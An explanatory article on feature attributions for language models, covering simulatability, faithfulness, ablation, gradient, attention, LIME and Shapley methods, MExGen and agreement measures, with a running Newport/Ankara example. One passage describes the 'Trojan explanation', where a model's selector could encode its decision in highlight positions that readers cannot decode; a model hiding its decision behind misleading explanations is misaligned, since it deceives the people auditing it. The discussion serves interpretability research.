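# Can feature attributions predict what a language model will do and which knowledge it uses?

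## Attribution explanations and the test of prediction

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each piece of a language model's input, that estimates how much each piece contributed to a particular output. Developers and researchers use attributions to explain why a model gave its answer, usually by showing a reader the few highest-scoring words. One way to check such an explanation is to see whether it helps a person or a program predict the model's behaviour, a property researchers call simulatability.

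*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the behaviour to be predicted. A model has to complete a sentence about where Newport County A.F.C., a Welsh football club, has its headquarters. From memory, it answers "Newport". The researchers then add a false passage that places the headquarters in Ankara, Turkey. The model now answers "Ankara" if it follows the passage and "Newport" if it disregards it.

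"Newport" here comes from parametric knowledge, the information stored in the model's weights during training. "Ankara" comes from contextual knowledge, the information in the text supplied with the question. The difference matters to people who use a model to answer questions from documents, because they often can't tell from the answer alone whether the model used the document.

The model produces either answer by the same procedure. It takes the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a number called a logit for every token that could come next. It then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities. If the logit of "Ankara" exceeds that of "Newport" by 2, "Ankara" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The model outputs one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next.

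For one such output with an input of *n* tokens, an attribution method returns a vector φ(*x*) = (φ₁, …, φₙ), in which a larger φᵢ means that token *i* contributed more to the answer. When an answer has several tokens, Sun and colleagues explain the logit of the first. Some methods remove tokens and measure how the logit changes, while others use gradients or the model's internal attention weights. In an invented example, the vector for the answer "Ankara" gives 0.41 to "Ankara" in the passage, 0.17 to "Turkey", 0.12 to "headquarters" and less than 0.05 to everything else. Highlighting the top three tokens marks those three words and omits the rest of the vector.

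### Simulatability

Judging an explanation by the predictions it supports is an older idea than today's language models. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, called a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They summarized large image collections using typical and atypical examples. In their pilot study, people looked at such examples and assigned a new image to one of several groups, so the task did not involve a model's mistakes.

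In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that much evaluation of interpretability rested on knowing it when one sees it, and they proposed several simple experiments with people instead. In one, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". The person must therefore predict the model's mistakes too. If the model will call a hostile film review positive, the correct prediction is "positive". The experiment thus tests the person's knowledge of the model rather than their knowledge of films.

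Later work mostly keeps this sense. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. The simulator is the person or system that makes the predictions, and the target model is the model whose behaviour it tries to predict. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as simulators.

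### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, the simulator predicts the target model's output from the input and, in some designs, the explanation for that input. Other designs withhold the explanation because the original design had a flaw: many explanations reveal the output. LIME, for instance, approximates the model around one input with a simple linear formula, and its display includes a predicted probability for the output. A person can copy that probability without learning anything about how the model works, a fault known as label leakage.

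Hase and Bansal therefore separated the explained examples from the test examples. Their participants studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs, which never came with explanations. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output on the new inputs again. In the football case, a participant would study several questions with false passages, along with the model's answers and highlights, and then predict how the model would respond to a false passage about another club.

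In counterfactual simulation, which stays closer to a single case, the simulator sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. For example, a simulator might see the Ankara passage, the answer "Ankara" and a highlight on that word, and have to predict the answer after an experimenter replaces "Ankara" with "Calgary". Someone who takes the highlight as a sign that the model copies from the passage will predict "Calgary". Doshi-Velez and Kim used the same name for a harder task, in which participants would work out which change to the input produces a desired output. Hase and Bansal had people predict the effect of ready-made edits instead, because this is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits.

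Experimenters also have to decide what to do when an explanation has no bearing on the changed input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) lets readers abstain. It treats a reader's understanding as a function *h* that maps a new input *x′* to either a predicted output or the symbol ⊥, for "cannot tell". A good explanation should then apply to inputs other than the one it explains, and the predictions readers draw from it should match what the model does. Hase and Bansal instead required a prediction on every input, because an explanation that applied to only a handful of cases would score well if readers could skip the hard ones.

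The usual measure of success is the simulatability gain. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, write it for the counterfactual case, with the same simulator predicting twice, first without and then with the explanation:

Δ = score with explanation − score without explanation

Suppose a simulator gets 62 of 100 predictions right without highlights and 68 with them. The net gain is 6 percentage points, but the highlights might have corrected ten predictions and spoiled four. If highlights made no difference, and each of those fourteen changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as ten to four would still occur about 18% of the time. A gain of this size is weak evidence unless it is measured over several hundred predictions.

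### Faithfulness and plausibility

People also judge explanations by their faithfulness and plausibility, which both differ from simulatability. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. For an attribution, the reasoning process is the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

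An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. A highlighter that ignores the model and always marks the last city named in a passage might mark "Ankara", which looks like a sensible choice. But it would mark "Ankara" whether the model answered "Ankara" or "Newport", so the mark carries no information about the model's computation and can't improve anyone's predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar but more realistic case, a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people wrote. Its explanations will tend to read well, but they aren't guaranteed to be faithful.

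An explanation can also be faithful without having the other two properties. A second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), considers models with two components, a selector that picks out some words of the input and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful highlight because the predictor provably received nothing else. Yet the selector could make the decision itself and signal it by position, highlighting words at the start of the text for one class and at the end for another. The reader would then see arbitrary words that don't explain the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it could happen in practice, they trained a classifier on the positions of the highlights alone. On a set of news articles with four topics, it recovered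 the model's decision 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the type of model, against 25% for guessing. The positions therefore carried some information about the decision, though, as they acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictors used it.

The Trojan case also shows that simulatability depends on the simulator. A program that has learned the position code can predict the model's output from highlights that are useless to a person.

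The evidence a model needs to make a prediction can look like nonsense to people, even when it contains no hidden code. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes an experiment that removed words from inputs for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Often only one or two words remained. People shown only these words did much worse at the task than people shown the full text, and the words looked almost random to them.

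Jacovi and Goldberg's first paper illustrates the last combination with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights have no connection to how the model decided, but users would do better with them because they would trust the model at the right moments. In a task with two possible answers, a user who knows the correct one could also deduce the model's answer from the highlights. The explanation would lose its remaining plausibility under a simpler code that marks a comma whenever the model answers "Ankara" and a full stop whenever it answers "Newport". Anyone who had learned this code could predict the model's answer perfectly from an explanation that is neither faithful nor convincing.

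*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* relays a different view, in which simulatability is a special case of faithfulness where the predictor must be a person or a language model, not just any program. On that view, the comma code would count as faithful. This seems wrong for attributions, because an attribution score is an estimate of a token's contribution, and a predictor can succeed even when every estimate is false. A failed prediction is also only weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, since the explanation may be accurate and the reader unable to use it.

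An explanation's plausibility appears to be a poor guide to its simulatability in real cases as well as invented ones. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate the explanations they saw, and the ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped in counterfactual simulation.

### Why the baseline matters

A simulator can predict a model's output correctly because it knows the task, even if it knows nothing about the model. Its accuracy with an explanation therefore means little unless we also know its accuracy without one. For example, if a model and a person each classify 90% of the same film reviews correctly, they must agree on at least 80% of them, even if the person has never seen the model's output.

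Hase and Bansal partly addressed this problem by balancing the test items so that the model was right on half of them. A participant who always gives the true label then scores 50%, but their participants averaged 62.67% on film reviews before seeing any explanation. Some of the excess over 50% may come from what they learned from the 16 practice examples, which is a reason to give the baseline group the same examples and withhold only the explanations.

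Balancing is less effective when the simulators are language models. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave such simulators a description of the task and the class names, but no explanations or examples of the target model's behaviour. The simulators still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Because the target model was right on half the items, agreement on those items can contribute at most 0.5 to the score. The other 0.2 must come from items the target model got wrong, which means the simulators matched at least 40% of its errors without having seen any of them. The most likely reason is that some texts are ambiguous or have doubtful labels, and both models read them the same way. On these datasets, a score of 0.75 with highlights would seem to show that the highlights had given the simulator insight into the target model, even though they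 had added 0.05 or less.

When the simulators in the two-phase design are people, practice could account for some of any gain between phases. Hase and Bansal's participants always made their predictions without explanations first, and by the second phase they had studied the same examples twice. A program that starts afresh for each prediction does not have this problem.

### Predicting the answer and predicting its source

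So far the simulator has had to predict the target model's answer. Sun and colleagues also use "simulatability" for a different task, in which a program receives the top scores from an attribution vector and predicts whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. The two tasks are nearly the same when the passage contradicts the model's memory. The answer "Ankara" indicates that the model used the passage, and "Newport" indicates that it used memory, so anyone who can predict the answer can also name its source.

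When the passage is true, predicting the model's answer doesn't show where that answer came from. If the text correctly places the club in Newport, the model will very probably answer "Newport", and a simulator can predict that without highlights. Conversely, a simulator may know that the model is relying on the passage and still be unable to predict its answer if the passage mentions two cities.

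The Ankara passage describes the club as based in Newport, Wales, before it places the headquarters in Turkey, and the club's name also contains "Newport". Sun and colleagues label the source by the answer, so "Newport" counts as memory even though a model could have copied it from the text. This convention is reasonable for most purposes, but it means the "known" source is inferred from the model's behaviour rather than read directly from its computation.

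Sun (2026) reports in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that highlighted tokens can score well on the usual tests of faithfulness and still be poor indicators of whether the model used the passage.

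## How token attribution scores are computed

A token's score depends on the model, the attribution method, and three choices the researcher makes first: which pieces of the input can receive scores, which number the scores are meant to explain, and what counts as removing a piece. Different choices can highlight different tokens for the same answer.

### Features, outputs and absence

Features are the pieces of input that receive scores. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), they may be tokens, sentences or paragraphs, and they may cover all or only part of the input. Token scores are the most detailed, but a model may split a rare place name into fragments that mean little to a reader. Sentence scores are easier to read and take less computation, but they can't show which of two cities in a sentence the model relied on.

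Language models complicate the choice because each token they generate is an output at one step and part of the input at every later step. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." The words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", so an attribution for "noir" can correctly give them high scores. But someone who wants to know which English word led to "noir" is looking for "black". Nguyen therefore asks researchers to state which score an attribution explains, what it holds fixed, which output it concerns, how the model generates text, and which features can receive a score.

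To see how much it matters which tokens are eligible to receive scores, Nguyen computed attributions for one model's answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total absolute score, the question 25%, the system prompt (which contains standing instructions) 10%, and the tokens that mark the chat format 36%. Nguyen then held the generated tokens fixed, so they stayed in the input but could not receive scores. This also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. On average, the old and new top fives shared only 56% of their tokens.

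The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so the exact shares probably won't carry over to other settings, but the risk of misreading them is more general. The scores measure what helped to predict the next token, given everything already written. If a model invents a fact in a summary and the attribution falls mostly on the preceding words of the summary, the source document may still have played a part by shaping those words. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding that it played none.

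Even for a single output token, a researcher can explain its logit, its probability or the logarithm of its probability. All three rise together when nothing else changes, but they respond differently to the input. If *z*ᵥ is the logit of token *v* and *p*ᵥ its probability, the gradient (rate of change) of the answer's log-probability is

∇ log *p*ₐ = ∇*z*ₐ − Σᵥ *p*ᵥ ∇*z*ᵥ

The subtracted term is the average of the gradients of all the logits, weighted by probability. Suppose the word "headquarters" raises the logit of every city by 1, so its score for the logit of "Ankara" is about 1. If nearly all the probability is already on cities, its score for the log-probability of "Ankara" is close to 0, because it raises the logits of the other cities just as much. Nguyen found rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 between attributions for the three quantities, where 1 would mean that the tokens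 were ranked in the same order.

The remaining decision is how to remove a feature. Sun replaces a token with the padding token, a filler that models use to make texts equally long. Other researchers set the token's internal representation to zero, delete the token, or have another model fill the gap. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish between replacing a feature without regard to the rest of the input and replacing it with values that are likely given the rest. The two methods give the same result only when features are independent, and the words in a text are not. For example, if "Ankara" is removed from "located in Ankara, Turkey", a likely replacement is "Ankara" itself. Filling the gap with likely words would often restore the original word, making it look less important than if it were deleted.

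### Feature ablation

Ablation is the most direct method. Write *f*ₐ(*x*) for the logit of answer *a* on input *x*, and *x*₋ᵢ for the same input with token *i* replaced or removed. The score is

φᵢ = *f*ₐ(*x*) − *f*ₐ(*x*₋ᵢ)

If the logit of "Ankara" is 9.0 on the full input and 5.5 when a padding token replaces "Ankara" in the passage, the word's score is 3.5. A negative score means that the token lowers the answer's logit, since the logit rises when padding replaces the token.

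Each score directly measures how the model's output changes when one token is removed and the rest stay, but not how it changes when two are removed together. The altered text may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the change comes from the text being unusual rather than from the missing token. Sun suggests this is one reason ablation scores varied so much across models and datasets in experiments on context use.

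### Gradient norms and gradient times input

Gradient methods estimate the effect of a change without making it. A language model first converts each token into an embedding *e*ᵢ, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The gradient *g*ᵢ = ∇ᵢ *f*ₐ measures how fast the answer's logit changes as each of those numbers changes. The gradient is as long as the embedding, so a method has to reduce it to one score per token.

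One way to score a token is to measure the size of its gradient. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, while the software toolkit *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019) takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Neither gradient norm can be negative, so the score can't show whether a token supports or opposes the answer.

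Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

φᵢ = *g*ᵢ · *e*ᵢ

If the logit changed at a constant rate as the embedding shrank to zero, the total drop would be exactly *g*ᵢ · *e*ᵢ. Gradient times input is therefore a linear estimate of the ablation score when ablation means setting the token's embedding to zero.

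The estimate fails where the logit has levelled off. For example, suppose a model has a single input *x* and the output *f*(*x*) = min(2*x*, 1), which rises until *x* = ½ and then stays at 1. At *x* = 1 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives the feature a score of 0, but removing the feature by setting *x* to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method measures the gradient all the way from a baseline *e*′, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the real input *e*. Their suggested baseline for text is an embedding of zeros, while Sun uses a sequence of padding tokens. The path is a straight line, and a number α between 0 and 1 marks the position along it:

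φᵢ = (*e*ᵢ − *e*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ *f*ₐ(*e*′ + α(*e* − *e*′)) dα

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 2 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 1, so the feature gets a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

This agreement is an instance of a property called completeness. At any point on the path, a small step forward changes the logit at a rate of Σᵢ (*e*ᵢ − *e*′ᵢ) · ∇ᵢ *f*ₐ. Adding up that rate over the whole path gives the total change in the logit, and the same sum, split by token, gives the scores. Hence

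Σᵢ φᵢ = *f*ₐ(*e*) − *f*ₐ(*e*′)

The scores thus divide the difference in output between the real input and the baseline among the features, and they depend on which baseline the researcher picks. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), the two features get ½ each. From (1, 0), they get 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Each set of scores is correct for its baseline.

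In practice, programs approximate the integral with an average over a limited number of points. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5% of the integral. Sun used 10, so coarse approximation could be part of the reason if integrated gradients perform badly in Sun's work.

More steps don't always help, because the completeness argument assumes that the logit changes smoothly. Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. Along the path, the router abruptly switches sub-networks, causing jumps in the logit that the gradients don't reflect. The median gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in the logit was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the router's selection to the one it had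 made for the real input, the gap shrank steadily, from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200, which suggests that the switching caused much of the error. But an incomplete attribution can still be informative. On the same model, removing tokens in the order of their scores did more damage than removing them in random order for 91% of the outputs tested.

### Attention weights

Attention scores come from weights that the model already computes. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. At every position in the text, a head gives each token up to that point a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head uses them to mix information from those tokens into the current position.

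A model has far too many heads to show a reader all their weights, so Sun selects one. The procedure looks at the last layer and compares each head's contribution with the numbers that the model uses to compute the answer's logit. It picks the head with the closest match, in effect the one that pushes hardest towards the answer. The attribution is then

φᵢ = *A*(*h*, *i*)

where *A*(*h*, *i*) is the weight that the selected head *h* gives to token *i* at the moment the model produces the answer. Sun's own method, MechLight, also reads off one head's weights but searches all layers for the head that most favours one candidate answer over another.

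An attention weight shows how much a head drew on a position, which is only loosely related to how much the token there supported the answer. The information the head collected may have little effect on the logit, and other heads may cancel it. By the last layer, a word's position also holds information that earlier layers brought in from other words. A high weight on the full stop after "Turkey" might mean that earlier layers had gathered the sentence's content there.

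### LIME's local linear model

LIME treats the model as a closed box. The input to its linear formula is a list *z* of ones and zeros that records which features are present. The formula is

*g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φₙ*z*ₙ

so each feature adds a fixed amount φᵢ when it is present, whatever else is there. Sarpong and Commey describe this as the common form behind LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients, which differ in how they arrive at the coefficients.

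LIME finds its coefficients by experiment. It creates many versions of the input with random features missing, runs the model on each, and then chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σⱼ π(*z*ⱼ) [*f*ₐ(*z*ⱼ) − *g*(*z*ⱼ)]² + λ*R*(φ)

The term in brackets is the error of the simple formula on version *j*. The weight π makes errors count more for versions close to the original, and the last term can penalise large or numerous coefficients.

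LIME's coefficients depend on which altered versions of the text it samples. By default, it removes a random number of features, from one to all of them with equal probability, so on average about half the text is missing. The coefficients may therefore describe the model's behavior on scattered fragments more accurately than its behavior on the original passage.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players. For attributions, the players are the features. The proceeds *v*(*S*) are the answer's logit when only the features in the set *S* are present, minus its value when none are. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

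φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. The expression is easier to grasp as a procedure. Start with no features, add them one at a time in random order, and note how much the logit changes when *i* arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

The scores add up to the total change in the logit, as with integrated gradients. Interchangeable features get equal scores, and a feature that never makes a difference gets 0. When the payoffs of two games are added together, each feature's scores add too. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total has all these properties. But the proof does not determine *v*, so the scores still depend on how a feature is made absent.

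Computing the values exactly requires a run of the model for each of the 2ⁿ sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible for more than 20 features. One alternative is to sample some of the orders. Another, KernelSHAP, uses LIME's procedure with particular weights. A version that keeps *k* of the *n* features has the weight

π = (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) · *k* · (*n* − *k*)]

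where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *n*. With these weights and every possible version of the input, the coefficients equal the Shapley values exactly. With a sample of versions, they are estimates.

The methods differ enormously in cost. The table shows the number of times each has to run the model to explain one output token.

| Method | Runs for *n* features | Runs for 120 tokens |
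|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | *n* + 1 | 121 |
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, *m* steps | *m* forward, *m* backward | 10 of each in Sun's setup |
| Attention weights of a selected head | 1 forward | 1 forward |
| LIME | Thousands by default | Thousands |
| Shapley values, exact | 2ⁿ | About 10³⁶ |
| Shapley values, 50 sampled orders | 50(*n* − 1) + 2 | 5,952 |

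A forward run computes the output, and a backward run computes the gradients. The methods that take less compute require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell the use of a model often don't provide.

### Two tokens, either of which is enough

Suppose a passage mentions "Ankara" twice, and the model answers "Ankara" as long as at least one mention remains. The score to be explained is 1 if at least one mention remains and 0 if neither does.

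Ablation compares the full passage with the passage missing one mention. The score is 1 in both cases, so each mention gets 1 − 1 = 0. Shapley values average each mention's contribution over the two orders in which the mentions can be added. The first mention added raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each mention comes first in one order, so each gets (1 + 0)/2 = ½.

Deleting both mentions changes the model's answer, but deleting only one has no effect. A reader of the ablation scores would naturally infer that the model ignored both mentions and perhaps answered from memory. In a counterfactual simulation, that reader would wrongly predict that the answer stays the same when the experimenter deletes both. A reader of the Shapley values might infer that each mention contributes half of the effect, and so wrongly predict that deleting one would weaken or overturn the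 answer.

Other rules can produce the same scores:

| How the score depends on the two tokens | Ablation | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Both are necessary | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Each adds one half | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Neither matters | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ablation gives redundant tokens the same scores as irrelevant ones. Shapley values separate those two cases, but a pair of tokens gets the same Shapley values whether either token is enough for the answer, both are needed, or each contributes half of the model's score. Deleting one token has no effect in the first case, eliminates the answer in the second and halves the model's score in the third.

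Most of the other methods agree with either ablation or Shapley values. The function *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂ equals the score when each input is 0 or 1 and fills in the values between. At (1, 1) both its gradients are 0, so gradient times input gives each token 0, as ablation does. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0, so integrated gradients give each token ½, as Shapley values do. LIME gives each token ½ if it weights all four combinations equally, and 0 if it uses only the full passage and the two versions with one mention missing.

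No choice of method fully solves the problem, because two scores, one per token, can't describe how the model behaves on all four combinations of the tokens being present or absent. It would help to add a third number, the effect of having both tokens minus the sum of their separate effects. This number is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when either token is enough, 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when both are necessary, and 0 when each adds one half. Some methods score pairs of tokens, but 120 tokens form 7,140 pairs, far more than a reader can take in.

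This kind of redundancy is probably common in real documents, which tend to repeat their main points. Even the sentence about Newport County contains both "Ankara" and "Turkey", and "Turkey" alone might be enough to suggest the capital.

### Answers of several tokens

The methods described so far explain one number, but most answers contain several tokens. Explaining only the first token, as Sun does, works when that token determines the answer, but less well when the answer begins with "The" or when two candidate answers begin with the same token.

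Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues developed a fuller procedure called MExGen, which they describe in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2025). It explains summaries of a document and answers to questions about one, and it needs no access to the model's gradients. It begins by turning the whole answer into a single number, a step they call scalarising. When the model's probabilities are available, the number is the average log-probability of the original answer *y*, whose ℓ tokens stay fixed while the input *x* changes:

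*S*(*x*) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

The model doesn't have to write a new answer. MExGen measures how probable the old one remains after part of the document has gone.

When a company provides only a model's text output, the model answers again from the altered document, and a smaller model measures how similar the new answer is to the original. In one example, the question is where Beyoncé was born. Without the sentence that mentions Houston, the model answers "Not in the context", which scores 0.01 for similarity to the original answer.

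Attributions differ noticeably depending on whether they are based on log-probability or on text similarity. On news summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 between scores based on log-probability and scores based on five measures of similarity. Two of those measures, which both compare the meanings of texts, had a correlation of 0.91. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought that highlights based on one of the similarity measures better explained how the model had produced its summary, against 35% for log-probability. These judgements are evidence that the highlights are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model.

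Once MExGen has a number to explain, it divides the document into sentences and scores each one. All three of its scoring methods delete units of text. Filling the gaps with plausible words from another model showed no measurable benefit when tested.

- Leave-one-out is feature ablation applied to larger units.
- C-LIME is a cheaper form of LIME. It uses 5 or 10 altered documents per unit instead of thousands in total, and deletes at most two or three units at a time.
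- L-SHAP is an approximation to Shapley values that deletes a unit only in combination with its near neighbours, which lie at most one or two units away.

The final stage adds detail where it seems most useful. MExGen rescales the scores ξ of the units to run from −1 to 1:

ψᵢ = 2(ξᵢ − min ξ)/(max ξ − min ξ) − 1

It then selects the *k* highest-scoring units that also reach a threshold, splits them into phrases or words, and scores the new mix of large and small units. For question answering, the researchers set *k* to 1 and used no threshold, so only the top sentence was split into words. For summaries by their smallest model, they split up to three sentences, with a threshold of about ⅓. For larger models, they split the top quarter.

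For a document of six sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out over all the words takes 121 runs, and MExGen takes 7 to score the sentences. Both counts include one run on the full document. MExGen then splits the highest-scoring sentence into words, which leaves 25 units and takes at most 25 more runs, so the total is at most 32.

These savings can make the scores less reliable when the input contains redundant information. The MExGen experiments with larger models used only leave-one-out for sentences. If two sentences both contain the answer, each may score close to 0, and MExGen may then split some other sentence into words. At the finer level, if two sufficient phrases lie more than two units apart, L-SHAP never deletes both at once and gives each of them 0 instead of ½. C-LIME can delete distant units together, but for 40 units it makes only 200 runs, five per unit, so it never tries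 most of the 780 possible pairs.

### One answer against another

An ordinary attribution mixes several reasons for an answer. In "Can you stop the dog from", the word "from" does much to explain why "barking" follows, since it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". It does nothing to explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying". Yin and Neubig therefore proposed contrastive attributions, which explain the difference between the logit *f*ₐ of the answer and the logit *f*ₒ of some other token. For gradient times input, the score becomes

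φᵢ = ∇ᵢ(*f*ₐ − *f*ₒ) · *e*ᵢ

and for ablation it becomes

φᵢ = [*f*ₐ(*x*) − *f*ₐ(*x*₋ᵢ)] − [*f*ₒ(*x*) − *f*ₒ(*x*₋ᵢ)]

In both cases, the contrastive score is the ordinary score for one answer minus the ordinary score for the other. Suppose "headquarters" raises the logits of "Ankara" and "Newport" by 1.5 each. Its ordinary score for "Ankara" is 1.5, and its contrastive score for "Ankara" over "Newport" is 0. If "Wales" raises the logit of "Newport" by 1 and leaves that of "Ankara" unchanged, its contrastive score is −1.

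Contrasting two tokens also removes one of the arbitrary choices described earlier, whether to explain logits or log-probabilities. The attribution is the same either way, because the normalizing term that turns logits into log-probabilities is the same for both tokens and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

Yin and Neubig compared the two kinds of score on sentences in which grammar dictates a word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Across 12 such patterns and two language models, contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores didn't always do better than random numbers. The comparison assumes that the models rely on the same words as a grammarian would. Yin and Neubig also tested whether contrastive highlights help people predict a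 model's choice of word.

Contrastive attribution requires choosing an alternative answer to compare against. This is easy when a passage contradicts the model's memory, since there are two obvious candidates, but harder when the model could have given many different answers.

### From vector to highlight

Attribution vectors from different methods are on different scales, so researchers often normalise them before making comparisons. Sun and colleagues divide each score by the sum of the absolute values of all the scores, known as the L1 norm:

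φ̂ᵢ = φᵢ / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

Integrated gradients and ablation scores are normalized because the size of integrated gradients depends on the scale of the embeddings and ablation can produce negative scores. Attention weights are left unchanged because they already add up to 1.

Normalising preserves the order, signs and ratios of the scores but discards their overall size. Suppose the scores are 4 for "Ankara", 1 for "Turkey", −2 for "Wales" and 1 in total for everything else. The absolute values add up to 8, so the normalised scores of the three words are 0.5, 0.125 and −0.25. If every raw score were a hundred times smaller, the normalised scores would be the same, even though the input would barely affect the logit instead of moving it by several points. Losing the overall size is a serious problem for someone trying to find out whether a model used a passage at all. If the vector covers the question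 as well as the passage, normalising does preserve the passage's share of the total.

Sun and colleagues rank tokens from the highest score to the lowest, so a word that strongly opposed the answer ranks below words that had no effect. In the example, a short highlight would leave out "Wales", although it had the second-largest effect. Ranking by absolute value would include it, and marking positive and negative scores in different colours would show that "Ankara" and "Wales" had opposite effects.

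The last step is to keep only the *k* highest-scoring tokens. Sun and colleagues mainly use five, reasoning that people tend to attend to only a few causes. The number stays the same whether one token dominates or the scores are spread evenly. If they were spread evenly over 120 tokens, the five selected would hold about 4% of the total. Longer features also tend to accumulate higher scores, so MExGen divides each score by the feature's number of tokens when it ranks its mixture of sentences and words for testing.

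A person shown a highlight usually sees the selected words without their exact scores. The program that Sun and colleagues use as a simulator instead receives the top scores without the words. It can learn that a concentrated attribution tends to accompany one source of answers, but its input doesn't show whether the highest score belongs to "Ankara" or to a comma.

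## How attribution vectors are compared and checked by deletion

Two attribution methods applied to the same answer can give different vectors over the same tokens, so researchers measure how closely the vectors agree. They also test a single vector by deleting the tokens it ranks highest and recording how the model's output changes.

### Measures of agreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared. Most relied on the set of top features, typically the top five to ten.

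Top-*k* overlap follows that habit. If *T*ₖ(φ) is the set of the *k* tokens with the largest scores in φ, ignoring their signs, then for two vectors φ and ψ

overlap = |*T*ₖ(φ) ∩ *T*ₖ(ψ)| / *k*

Sign agreement is stricter, and counts a shared token only if both methods give it the same sign. Spearman's rank correlation uses every token. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between token *i*'s ranks in the two vectors, and there are no ties,

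ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ *d*ᵢ² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders. Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves:

cos(φ, ψ) = Σᵢ φᵢψᵢ / (√Σᵢ φᵢ² · √Σᵢ ψᵢ²)

These measures can give very different results for the same pair of vectors, as in this invented example:

| Token | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Ankara | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.02 |
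| headquarters | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| located | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| in | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The cosine is 0.648/0.652, or 0.99, so the vectors look almost identical. The top two tokens are "Ankara" and "Turkey" for A, and "Ankara" and "in" for B, so the top-2 overlap is ½. The rank differences are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 20, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0. If B's value for "Ankara" were −0.80 instead, the overlap would still be ½, but sign agreement would drop to 0 and the cosine to −0.97.

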